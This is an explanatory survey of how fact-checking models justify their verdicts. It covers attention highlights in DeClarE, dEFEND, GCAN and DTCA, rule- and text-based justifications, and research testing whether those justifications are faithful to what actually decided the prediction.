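# Post-hoc explanations for fact-checking models: what attention weights, logic rules and written summaries show about a verdict

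## What is a fact-checking model, and what would count as explaining its verdict?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. Organizations such as PolitiFact and Snopes do this by hand, and a single check can take a professional several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021). Automated fact-checking uses software to do part of this work. A fact-checking model takes a claim and some evidence (texts, or facts from a database) and predicts a verdict, a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

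Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because most systems don't assess whether their evidence is reliable. These systems treat some source, often Wikipedia, as trustworthy, and the verdict records whether the claim agrees with it.

Unlike a journalist's fact-check, a model's label comes without reasons, so researchers have built systems that attach a justification to it. A justification is anything a system shows a reader as the reason for a verdict, such as a few highlighted words, a chain of logical rules or a paragraph of prose. It may have very little to do with how the model arrived at the label.

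### One claim through the pipeline

Most systems split fact-checking into steps. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) illustrates these steps with the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English.

Claim detection comes first and decides whether a claim is worth checking. Many research systems skip this step and start with a given claim. Document retrieval then fetches candidate texts from Wikipedia or the web, often with fairly simple tools such as keyword weighting, a search engine or name matching. Evidence selection picks the few sentences relevant to the claim. Here there are two: Brian Helgeland directed *Legend*, and he holds only US citizenship.

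The next step is verdict prediction, sometimes called veracity prediction or relation prediction. A model, nearly always a neural network, compares the selected sentences with the claim and outputs a label, in this case false. Researchers usually treat this as textual entailment, which means deciding whether the evidence, taken as true, implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Some systems label each piece of evidence separately and then merge the labels. Finally, the system produces a justification, which for this claim could be that the director, Helgeland, is American, not English.

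That sentence explains only why the label is false given those two pieces of evidence, not why the system had those two and no others. An earlier film called *Legend*, from 1985, was directed by Ridley Scott, who is English. If retrieval, which happens two steps before the verdict, had returned the page for Scott's film, the same model could have answered "supported" with an equally tidy justification.

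*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) compared ten systems that offered explanations and found that all ten explained only the relation between claim and evidence. None showed how an earlier choice, such as which sentences to select, had affected the verdict. All ten also gave only "local" explanations, which cover a single prediction, rather than "global" ones, which describe how the model reaches its verdicts in general. Global explanations matter because if a model has learned to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contains certain words, an explanation of one verdict will make this look like a quirk of that case, and the pattern will show only across many claims.

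Later surveys mostly report the same. Guo and colleagues found that work on justifications had concentrated on claim verification, and they attributed this to it being the most scrutinized stage. In *Explainability of Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Vallayil, Nand and colleagues (2023) concluded that none of the systems they discussed gave global explanations. Vallayil et al. (2024) then proposed a framework that groups claims by theme to explain verdicts across a dataset as well as one at a time, but presented only initial results.

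Eldifrawi and colleagues define justification as explaining the verdict from the claim and the evidence already selected, so it doesn't cover how that evidence was retrieved. But they also describe a growing group of "multi-hop" systems, which break a claim into parts and check each part against the evidence before giving a verdict. For a claim about the director of *Interstellar*, such a system first establishes what *Interstellar* is, then who directed it, then when the director was born. This lets a reader follow more, though not all, of how the system reached its verdict. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues reviewed 121 works up to the end of August 2026 in *SoK* (2026) and wrote that automated checkers generally don't record which document settled the question, or what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. Professional fact-checkers want explanations that trace the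 model's path and point to specific evidence, according to the interviews in *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025).

### Labels and data

The verdicts a model can give depend on the labels in its training data. Some datasets have two labels, and many have three, the third being "not enough information". PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale, and datasets built from its site often keep all six ratings. The in-between ratings are hard to explain because "half true" often describes a compound claim with one true part and one false part, so an explanation has to account for two verdicts.

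A verdict of "not enough information" is hard to explain for a different reason. Most explanation methods point to something in the input, so they have nothing to point to when the problem is missing evidence. Kotonya and Toni observe that a useful explanation would have to name that evidence.

Four sources of data come up again and again in research on explanations.

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, dates from 2018 and contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. It uses the three labels above. For supported and refuted claims, the annotators also marked the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute the claim, which sometimes come from several pages. Researchers can therefore test whether a system found the right evidence as well as the right label.

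The Snopes and PolitiFact collections are several datasets that different research groups gathered from fact-checking websites. One, by Andreas Hanselowski and colleagues, has 6,422 claims from Snopes with textual evidence. That group merged the ratings "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" into "not enough information", so this label covers some claims that Snopes had found to be partly true. Other groups paired claims with web search results that nobody had checked for relevance. FakeNewsNet labels about 23,000 whole news articles instead of single claims.

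LIAR is a set of 12,836 statements from PolitiFact, each with one of six labels and details such as the speaker's party, but no evidence. Tariq Alhindi and colleagues created LIAR-PLUS by adding summaries extracted from PolitiFact's articles. They intended the summaries to help models predict the verdict, and other researchers later reused them as reference examples of what an explanation should look like.

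PUBHEALTH, by Kotonya and Toni, contains 11,832 health claims from fact-checking, news review and news sites, each with one of four labels. Guo and colleagues describe it as the first dataset to deliberately include explanations.

A weakness of both LIAR-PLUS and PUBHEALTH is that their explanations come from articles journalists wrote after checking the claims. No such article exists for a new claim, and a system that needs one as input is summarizing a finished fact-check instead of performing its own. Guo and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that these articles are available.

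### Three families of explanation

Guo and colleagues sort the ways of producing a justification into three groups.

The first kind of explanation uses attention weights, which are numbers computed inside a neural network that set how much each part of the input contributes to a weighted sum. Researchers highlight the words or sentences with the largest weights for the reader. For the *Legend* claim, the highlighted words might be "U.S. citizenship".

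The second approach applies rules to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brian Helgeland, director of, *Legend*). The rules are Horn rules, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. A rule that would work here is "if X directed a film and X holds only US citizenship, then the film's director is not English". The justification is the rule and the triples that satisfy it. A person can read and check it directly, but the method only handles claims that fit into triples, and it can only use facts that somebody has put into the graph.

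The third family generates text. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary restates the content in new words. Abstractive summaries are pleasant to read but can contain information that appears nowhere in the evidence, a problem known as hallucination.

Warren and colleagues use a finer division of five kinds, adding counterfactual examples (a minimal change to the input that would alter the prediction) and case-based explanations (similar claims that people have given the same label). Large language models have also blurred the boundaries of the third family, because one model can now retrieve evidence, reason about it, decide the verdict and write the explanation.

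### How well "post-hoc" fits

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that someone reads off or produces after the prediction is made, and it is not guaranteed to be the procedure that made the prediction. In a built-in explanation, the account is that procedure. The surveys all make some version of this distinction. Kotonya and Toni contrast post-hoc explanations with "hard-wired" ones, and Vallayil and colleagues contrast them with model-based ones. However, the distinction sorts the three families of explanation in unexpected ways.

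A fact-checking network computes attention weights and uses them to reach its verdict. Reading the large weights as reasons for the verdict is a post-hoc interpretation, and it can be wrong because the network also does much else with its input. Deletion tests are one way to check this interpretation. They remove the highlighted words and measure how the prediction changes.

A rule given as an explanation may be the decision procedure itself. If a program derives "refuted" by applying a rule to two triples, printing the rule and the triples shows how it reached the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues emphasize that a second tool can replay a derivation from Horn rules, whereas a map of attention weights contains no derivation to replay. They extend the point to ProoFVer, a system in which a neural model writes a proof and the verdict is a fixed function of that proof, and call its explanations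 faithful by construction. They also note that, for logical methods in general, such a guarantee covers only the formula that the solver received. If the English sentence was translated into the wrong formula, the derivation can be valid but apply to a different claim. A system could also reach a verdict by other means and then look for rules that fit it.

Written summaries vary most. Eldifrawi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

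- separate models produce the verdict and the justification independently, and the two can contradict each other;
- the verdict comes first and goes into the model that writes the justification;
- one model produces both jointly;
- the justification comes first and the verdict follows from it.

In the first arrangement, the summarizer may be a second model that plays no part in the verdict. It reads the evidence and writes a sensible summary. If that summary matches what determined the first model's verdict, the match is luck or, at best, a sign that both models used the same facts.

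The second arrangement is still in use in *TRACE* (2025), a system for rating the reliability of statements on the web. One language model scores a statement, and a different one, with no special training for the job, receives the statement and the score and writes bullet points to justify the score. The developers call it a critical concern whether the justification reflects the scorer's rationale. As one safeguard, they changed the score before passing it to the second model, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and measured whether the text changed to match. Because this test doesn't examine the scorer's reasons, passing it shows only that the second model will write a justification for whatever score it receives.

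The newest systems write entire fact-checking articles. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry to an annual competition in automated fact-checking, presents full articles as the next stage after verdicts and short justifications. In another entry, *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), language-model agents write the article from the claim, its label and a set of evidence documents, and the system then audits the citations. Because the agents start with the label, the article argues for a given verdict and can't explain how anyone reached it. The audit helps show whether that argument is well sourced.

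When one language model writes both the verdict and the explanation, their order matters. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) describes systems that prompt a model to classify the claim and then explain, and others that ask for the explanation first, which can make the verdict more accurate. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation can influence the label only if it comes first. Even then, it may have had no effect, because the model might have answered "refuted" whatever explanation it wrote.

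### Faithfulness, plausibility and factual consistency

Whether a justification is any good depends on what one wants from it, and there are three properties that people often run together.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing or sensible the explanation looks to people. Both definitions are standard, and Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still uses them in much the same form. The thesis also uses *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve their goal. *Factual consistency* is whether a written justification agrees with the evidence.

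A model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, as an invented example shows. The claim is "Halvik closed its public library in 2019." The evidence is one sentence: "Halvik's public library opened in 1921 and has lent books every year since." The model correctly predicts "refuted". Suppose an engineer edits the evidence to find out what the prediction depends on. Removing the words about lending books doesn't change the verdict, but replacing 1921 with 2019 flips it to "supported". The model is treating the year in the evidence as the year of closure, and it predicts "refuted" because that year differs from the one in the claim.

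Here are four justifications for the same verdict.

1. "The library closed in 1921, not in 2019." This one is faithful, because it gives the comparison that produced the label. It contradicts the evidence, and nobody who has the evidence open will find it convincing.
2. "The council considered closing the library in 2019 but dropped the plan after protests." This is plausible. It clashes with nothing in the evidence, but the evidence doesn't support a word of it, and it has no bearing on what the model did.
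3. "The library in Halvik is a public library." The evidence bears this out, so it is factually consistent. As a reason for the verdict it is useless, and it describes no part of the model's calculation.
4. "The library has lent books every year since 1921, so it did not close in 2019." This is plausible and factually consistent, and it is not faithful.

The fourth is the worrying one. A competent summarizer or a journalist would write the same thing, so a reader would conclude that the model can tell an opening from a closure. The reader would then trust the model on the next claim, where confusing the two could produce a wrong verdict.

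A highlight on "1921" would be partly faithful, because the year did decide the verdict. But it wouldn't show how the model used the year. Most readers would supply a sensible reason of their own (the library has been lending since 1921) and so arrive at the fourth justification. Factual consistency is hardly an issue for highlights, because they only mark words already in the text.

The literature uses the word "faithfulness" in more than one sense. In *FaithLens* (2025), which deals with "faithfulness hallucination", a text is faithful if the source document substantiates everything in it. This is factual consistency. Eldifrawi and colleagues use the word in yet another sense when they list "coherence" among the desirable properties of a justification, to mean that the justification agrees with the predicted verdict. All four Halvik justifications are compatible with "refuted", so they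 could all pass a test for that kind of agreement.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a stricter form of factual consistency, in which the justification must follow logically from the evidence the system actually used. As far as they know, nobody checks this in practice. Such a check would be worth having and would rule out the first two Halvik justifications. The fourth would pass, because it follows from the evidence and the evidence was the model's input, but the check would not show how the model used that input.

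This is also why faithfulness is hard to measure. Guo and colleagues called it a significant unaddressed challenge, and pointed out that neither human ratings nor comparisons with human-written explanations reliably separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones that look good. A panel of readers would choose the fourth Halvik justification, which would also score best in a comparison with the journalist's article, and only the engineer who swapped the years would have grounds to choose the first.

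## How are attention weights turned into an explanation?

Most early systems would have used attention weights to produce the highlight on "1921" in the Halvik example. Six of the ten systems that Kotonya and Toni compared worked this way. The explanation took almost no extra computation, because the network had already calculated the weights for its prediction.

### Attention from scratch

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. A word's starting vector, its embedding, is the same wherever the word occurs. The systems in this section then run a recurrent network over the text, which processes the words one at a time and updates a running vector at each step. The vector at each position is that word's hidden state. A bidirectional network does this from both ends of the text and joins the results, so each hidden state reflects the word itself and the words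 on both sides.

A passage of 100 words gives 100 hidden states, but the part of the network that makes the prediction needs one vector of fixed size. Early translation networks squeezed the whole sentence into such a vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was why those networks did badly on long sentences, and introduced attention as a remedy. It has three steps:

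1. A small learned network gives every position a score for its relevance to the current task, which in translation is choosing the next word.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one.
3. The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.

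Bahdanau and colleagues also drew the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The pattern looked right. For example, when the network wrote "zone" in "zone économique européenne", the weight fell on "Area" in "European Economic Area". Anyone who knows both languages can check that these words correspond. A similar grid for a fact-check is much harder to check by eye, because a verdict of "refuted" isn't a translation of any particular word in the evidence.

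### DeClarE

Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018), in *DeClarE*, used attention to explain verdicts on claims from Snopes and PolitiFact. The system takes a claim and web articles found by a search engine, extracts a relevant 100-word passage from each article, and scores the claim's credibility.

1. DeClarE averages the embeddings of the claim's words into a single vector.
2. It joins this claim vector to the embedding of each word in the passage and passes the pair through a learned layer. The layer ends in a function called tanh, which squeezes its output to between −1 and 1. The output is the word's score.
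3. Softmax turns the scores of all the words in the passage into attention weights.
4. Meanwhile, a bidirectional LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) produces a hidden state for each word. DeClarE multiplies each hidden state by the word's weight and averages the results into one vector for the passage.
5. It joins the passage vector to two source embeddings, which are learned vectors for the person who made the claim and the site that published the article. (The Snopes data has no speakers, so there it uses only the second.) Further layers turn all this into a score between 0 and 1.
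6. Once training is over, DeClarE averages the scores from all the articles to get the score for the claim.

The highlights show the weights from step 3, with darker shading for larger weights.

Averaging in step 1 discards word order. "The mayor sued the newspaper" and "the newspaper sued the mayor" have the same claim vector, so they produce the same highlights on any given passage.

Here is an invented example of steps 3 and 4. The claim is that Halvik closed its library, and the passage is just "library never closed". Hidden states in DeClarE contain 128 numbers for these datasets, but this example uses one. Suppose a higher number pushes the verdict towards "false".

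| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Attention weight | Hidden state | Weight × hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| library | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| never | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| closed | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

The three powers add up to 5.33, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The last column sums to 0.44. (DeClarE's formula also divides by the number of words, which shrinks everything equally.)

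"Closed" supplies 0.28 of the 0.44, nearly two-thirds, because its hidden state is three times as large as that of "never". A reader would still see "never" shaded darkest, because the highlight shows only the attention weight and leaves out the hidden state it is multiplied by.

The LSTM has already processed "never" when it reaches "closed", so the hidden state for "closed" mixes information from both words. The 0.9 applies to this mixture and may well stand for "never closed", but the shading falls only on "closed". Bahdanau and colleagues said of their own network that each hidden state holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the nearby words. The mismatch is slightly greater in DeClarE, which computes the score from the word's plain embedding, without any information about neighbouring words, and then multiplies the resulting weight by a hidden state that includes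 that information.

If the hidden states are all nearly the same, the weights hardly affect their weighted sum. If all three rows held 0.5, for example, the sum would be 0.5 whatever the weights were. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that hidden states in ordinary LSTM networks are very similar, and that shuffling the attention weights often barely changes the output. This result is part of a dispute, going back to 2019, over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

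DeClarE's use of tanh also limits how much weight a single word can get. If the published formulas are taken literally, with one score per word, every score is between −1 and 1, so the largest weight in a passage can be at most *e*² (about 7.4) times the smallest. In a passage of 100 words, a single word can get at most about 7% of the total weight, even if it scores 1 and all the others score −1. At least 93% of the weight is then on words that look unimportant in the highlight. In *Evidence-aware Fake News Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022) made a related criticism of attention in general: it reduces the weight of irrelevant words but never removes them. Their model deletes 40% of the evidence before the attention step, and its accuracy fell when they switched the deletion off.

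#### What goes around the highlights

The source embeddings join the calculation in step 5, after the attention step, so no highlight can show their influence. Popat and colleagues plotted these embeddings and found that they carry information about sources: sites known for fabricated stories were separated from mainstream outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and politicians with similar views were close together. If DeClarE marks down a claim mainly because of who said it, the attention weights over the article still sum to one, some words still get the darkest shading, and the reader sees an explanation made of words from the article.

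The highlighting also doesn't show the averaging in step 6. DeClarE's data has about seven articles per Snopes claim and eight per PolitiFact claim, and each article's score counts equally. A highlighted passage therefore explains, at best, the score of one article in seven or eight, and that score may contradict the final verdict.

Popat and colleagues tested versions of the model with parts removed. Macro F1 in the table below is an accuracy measure that gives true and false claims equal importance. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

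| Version of DeClarE | Snopes macro F1 | Snopes AUC | PolitiFact macro F1 | PolitiFact AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| LSTM and attention | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| LSTM and source embeddings | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

On PolitiFact, without source embeddings, adding attention raises AUC from 0.70 to 0.72 and leaves macro F1 at 0.66. Attention therefore helps a bit, and source embeddings help a bit more. A version without attention, which has no weights to display, already achieves most of the performance.

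This makes it harder to believe that the weights determine the verdict, but it doesn't prove that they are unimportant in the full model. Each row is a separately trained network, and in the full model everything from the article passes through the weighted sum. According to the published equations, the claim's words enter the network only through the attention scores. If the LSTM-only version is simply the full model minus the other parts, it scored 0.66 without receiving the claim as input. The claim could still have affected the result indirectly, because it determined which passages the search returned, and a passage may quote it.

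All these figures measure accuracy. To illustrate the explanations, Popat and colleagues printed highlighted passages for four claims, and they argued that the weights make the model transparent to users. They did not test whether the explanations were plausible or faithful, and Kotonya and Toni list DeClarE among the systems whose explanations nobody had evaluated.

### dEFEND

*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) labels whole news articles real or fake and uses Twitter comments about them to help explain the label. For an article claiming that the Obama administration gave citizenship to 2,500 Iranians, a useful comment might point out that presidents can't grant citizenship. Along with the label, dEFEND outputs two ranked lists, one of the article's sentences and one of the comments.

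It first builds a vector for every sentence and every comment, using recurrent networks with attention over the words. The next step is co-attention, which means that the weights on the sentences depend on the comments and the other way round. Call the matrix of sentence vectors S, with one column per sentence, and the matrix of comment vectors C, with one column per comment. W, A, B, u and v stand for numbers learned in training, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. With the letters slightly simplified, the equations are:

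```
F  = tanh(Cᵀ W S)
Hs = tanh(A S + (B C) F)
Hc = tanh(B C + (A S) Fᵀ)
p  = softmax(u Hs)
q  = softmax(v Hc)
```

F is a grid with a row for each comment and a column for each sentence, and each entry measures how strongly that comment and sentence are related. Hs represents each sentence using its own content and that of related comments. Hc does the same for each comment, using related sentences. The last two lines turn these representations into p, the weights on the sentences, and q, the weights on the comments.

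dEFEND then takes the weighted sum of the sentence vectors and the weighted sum of the comment vectors, joins the two sums, and predicts the label from them. The explanation consists of the sentences with the largest p and the comments with the largest q.

This design avoids some of DeClarE's problems. The final layer receives only the two weighted sums, so nothing bypasses the attention step. dEFEND also encodes each comment separately, so the weight on a comment applies to a vector that contains only that comment. Sentences do get mixed, because a recurrent network runs across them. But p and q each sum to one, and neither list shows how much the sentences mattered compared with the comments. If the label depended almost entirely on the article's writing style, the list of comments would look the same. The weights also don't show which label a comment favoured, so a comment near the top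 may have pushed the prediction towards "real".

#### How Shu and colleagues tested the explanations

Unlike the developers of DeClarE, Shu and colleagues did evaluate their explanations, in two ways.

To test how well dEFEND ranks sentences, the researchers compared its ranking with the top sentences chosen by ClaimBuster, which they treated as the right answer. ClaimBuster is a program that scores sentences from 0 to 1 for how much they contain a factual claim worth checking, and it was trained on tens of thousands of human-labeled sentences from past election debates. dEFEND's ranking matched ClaimBuster's better than the ranking from HAN, an attention network that uses only the article, and HAN did better than random choice. On PolitiFact articles, dEFEND's mean average precision (where 1 is a perfect match) passed 0.8 when a sentence next to one of ClaimBuster's top sentences also counted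 as a hit.

ClaimBuster has no information about whether an article is fake or what dEFEND predicted. The test therefore shows that dEFEND tends to highlight sentences that make factual claims, which is sensible for an explanation. It roughly measures plausibility, using a program in place of a human judge.

For the comments, they recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used 50 fake articles. Each worker saw an article (only the first 500 words if it was long) and two lists of five comments. One list came from dEFEND and the other from HPA-BLSTM, a fake-news detector that also puts attention weights on comments. The order of the lists was random, and three workers chose between them for each article. The workers preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 choices (65%), and a majority preferred it for 32 of the 50 articles. All three workers chose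 dEFEND's list for 14 articles and HPA-BLSTM's for seven.

In a second task, workers rated every comment from 0 ("not explainable at all") to 4 ("highly explainable"). dEFEND scored 0.71 and HPA-BLSTM 0.55 on NDCG, which compares a ranking with the best possible one and gives more credit for good items near the top. Among the top five comments, 67% counted as relevant for dEFEND and 51% for HPA-BLSTM.

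These results are decent, but they measure plausibility, since the workers judged only how well a comment explained what was wrong with an article. The comparison was also fairly easy to win. Shu and colleagues note that the competing systems were not designed to find explanatory comments, and the worker test had no simple baseline, such as random comments or the comments most similar to the article. All 50 articles were fake, so the test provides no evidence about explanations for articles that dEFEND labels as real.

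#### How close the weights are

A ranked list hides how small the differences between the weights can be. Shu and colleagues published the weights for four comments on the article about Iranian citizenship:

| Comment (paraphrased) | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| The president has no power to give citizenship; that takes an act of Congress | 0.0160 |
| Aren't graft and payoffs normally an offense, even for an ex-president? | 0.0086 |
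| A fragment about walking away | 0.0080 |
| Wow, where will it end? | 0.0051 |

The dEFEND paper calls the second comment explanatory and the third unrelated, and presents the gap of 0.0006 between their attention weights as evidence that the model can tell such comments apart. But the "unrelated" fragment also got more weight than the fourth comment, which is at least a reaction to the story.

The top comment has about twice the weight of the next. But the four weights add up to less than 0.04, so more than 96% of the weight on comments is on ones that the example doesn't show. The PolitiFact articles in this dataset have about 217 comments each on average, and if the weight were spread evenly over that many comments, each would get 0.0046. The explanatory comment about graft and the fragment each have a little under twice that.

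Another problem, raised by Kotonya and Toni, is that dEFEND treats commenters as trustworthy. The model does not check whether a comment is true, so a confident but false rebuttal of a true story could rank first and look like a good explanation.

### GCAN and DTCA

Most people who share a post don't comment on it, so *GCAN* (Lu and Li, 2020) predicts whether a tweet is fake from its text and the profiles of the first 40 users who retweeted it. These profiles included how many followers each user had, whether the account was verified and how soon the user retweeted. GCAN highlights both words in the tweet and retweeters that it treats as suspicious.

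The highlights cover only two of the five vectors that GCAN's final layers receive. GCAN runs co-attention twice, once between the tweet and the sequence of retweeters, and once between the tweet and a graph linking retweeters with similar profiles. Each run produces two vectors, but Lu and Li show only the weights from the first run, because the features learned from the graph have no intuitive meaning. The fifth vector summarizes the sequence of retweeters and skips co-attention. A convolution also merges neighbouring retweeters in groups of three before the attention step, so a weight that appears to apply to one user applies to three in a row.

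GCAN reached accuracies of 0.88 and 0.91 on two Twitter datasets, where dEFEND, adapted to work without comments, reached 0.74 and 0.70. As Kotonya and Toni point out, this compares the systems' predictions, not their explanations. The evidence for the explanations is a few examples. In one fake tweet the largest weights were on "breaking" and "strict", and in one true tweet they were on "confirmed" and "irrelevant". Lu and Li consider these words consistent with known patterns in fake and real news, but this is their own impression of plausibility. The highlighted words also have little to do with whether either tweet is true, since a false tweet can also contain the word "confirmed".

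*DTCA* (Wu, Rao and colleagues, 2020) adds a more readable component, a decision tree. DTCA checks claims on Twitter against the replies to them, and the tree chooses which replies to use by comparing three numbers with thresholds: the reply's similarity to the claim, the credibility of the person replying, and the credibility of the reply itself. Co-attention between the claim and the chosen replies then produces the verdict and the weights on individual words. DTCA highlights the chosen replies, with their three numbers, and the heavily weighted words in both the claim and the replies.

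The tree is the procedure that selects the replies, so anyone can rerun it to see why a reply was included. Wu and colleagues call their approach post-hoc and cite dEFEND as an example of "intrinsic" explainability, a label Shu and colleagues also use. This report uses the terms in almost the opposite way. The tree is a built-in explanation of one step, and reading attention weights as reasons is post-hoc in both systems.

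A transparent rule can still be crude. A replier's credibility is the sum of points for profile features, up to a maximum of 29, with 10 points for having at least 500 followers. One reply that DTCA selected as evidence asks where the story was reported and adds an insult. It scored 0.66 for its author's credibility and 0.71 for its own.

Wu and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the replies using PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about breaking news. Accuracy was 73.2% with no replies, 79.9% with all of them and 82.5% with those chosen by the tree. This is limited evidence about the explanation. It shows that the replies affect predictions overall and that the tree's choices are useful, but not which reply or word settled a particular verdict. The paper gives only one worked example of the highlighted words, for a false claim about the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting, and doesn't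 test their plausibility or faithfulness.

### Later evaluations

None of these four papers reports deleting the highlighted words, sentences or comments for individual verdicts to check whether the predictions changed. Only dEFEND's explanations were tested systematically, and that test was for plausibility.

*EMIF* (2024), a later co-attention system that combines user comments with related news reports, also supports its explanations with a case study. The darkest shading falls on "significant evidence" in an article, and in the top comments users complain that there is no strong evidence. Like GCAN's examples, this is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

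*A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (2022) tested dEFEND's selected sentences differently, with ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference explanation. On both datasets, a system trained to write explanations scored much higher than dEFEND. But word overlap with a reference, too, measures plausibility.

Sun notes that every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the conclusions can differ between tasks and models. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) nevertheless measures faithfulness and plausibility side by side for a related task, classifying text as biased or not. The researchers compared the words that seemed to drive each prediction with words that experts had marked, and found only moderate agreement. Separately, they swapped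 internal values of the network between runs to find which components produced the prediction. Several attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) appeared to produce it together. The researchers concluded that neither kind of measurement can replace the other.

Attention can also guide written explanations. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a method that finds the pairs of phrases, such as one in the claim and one in the evidence, whose interaction most influences a language model, then prompts the model to discuss those pairs when explaining why it is uncertain. One version also steers the model's attention towards the pairs as it writes. In one experiment with a claim and three pieces of evidence, steering raised the score for covering the intended pairs from 0.27 to 0.41, but it also raised the score for bringing in irrelevant ones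 from 0.23 to 0.27. The reader gets sentences instead of shaded words, and the researchers at least check whether those sentences mention the pairs identified as influential.

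## Do attention highlights show what decided the verdict?

DeClarE and dEFEND presented attention weights as reasons without testing whether the weights determined the prediction. Other researchers began to test this in 2019 and disagreed about what the results meant. Most of their experiments used texts unrelated to fact-checking, such as film reviews and news articles. In a later test on fact-checking data, attention did about as badly as random choice.

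### Different weights, same output

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested both expectations, mainly on recurrent networks like the one in DeClarE. Their dataset closest to fact-checking was SNLI, where the network classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

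They compared attention with two other measures. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Each measure ranks the words, and Kendall's tau, a statistic for comparing two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

On SNLI, the average tau between attention and gradients was between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the predicted label, and with leave-one-out it was about 0.44. On a task of telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, tau with gradients was only about 0.1. When the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, tau with gradients rose to between 0.53 and 0.59 on SNLI and about 0.65 on the hockey and baseball posts. They suspect that tau was lower with the recurrent network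 because its hidden states mix words together.

A low correlation doesn't prove that attention is the measure at fault. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth and that irrelevant words can add noise to tau. Their main defence is that leave-one-out agrees much better with gradients than with attention. This held on every dataset except SNLI, so the defence is weakest for the task that most resembles fact-checking.

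To test the second expectation, they kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while another set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction.

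It is fairly easy to find different attention weights that give the same weighted sum. In the invented DeClarE example, the passage was "library never closed", the hidden states were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and weights of 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31 gave a sum of 0.44. Weights of 0.575, 0 and 0.425 also give 0.44. With these weights, the darkest shading moves from "never" to "library" and "never" has no shading, but the verdict stays the same. A 100-word passage has far more sets of weights that give the same sum.

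So the displayed highlight is only one of many that fit the output. But the network computed just one set of weights, and those may still have influenced the output. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternatives. They also found an exception in which changing the weights did change the prediction. This happened when a network predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. The same might happen in a fact-check where one phrase of the evidence settles the claim.

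### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the hidden states correctly. This test is easier to pass because the mixing of words inside those states doesn't count against attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they still summed to one, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

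The researchers' networks sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews. For each text, the researchers erased the item with the highest weight and, separately, an item chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always had the larger effect, and when it didn't, the two weights were usually close. This is some evidence for attention as an explanation, but erasing the top item usually left the predicted label unchanged, even in networks that typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. Repetition may partly explain this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to identify the topic.

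To allow for repetition, Serrano and Smith then erased items from the top of the ranking down until the label changed. The better the ranking, the fewer items this should take. Ranking by attention often took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In ten of the 16 networks whose hidden states mix neighbouring words, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts.

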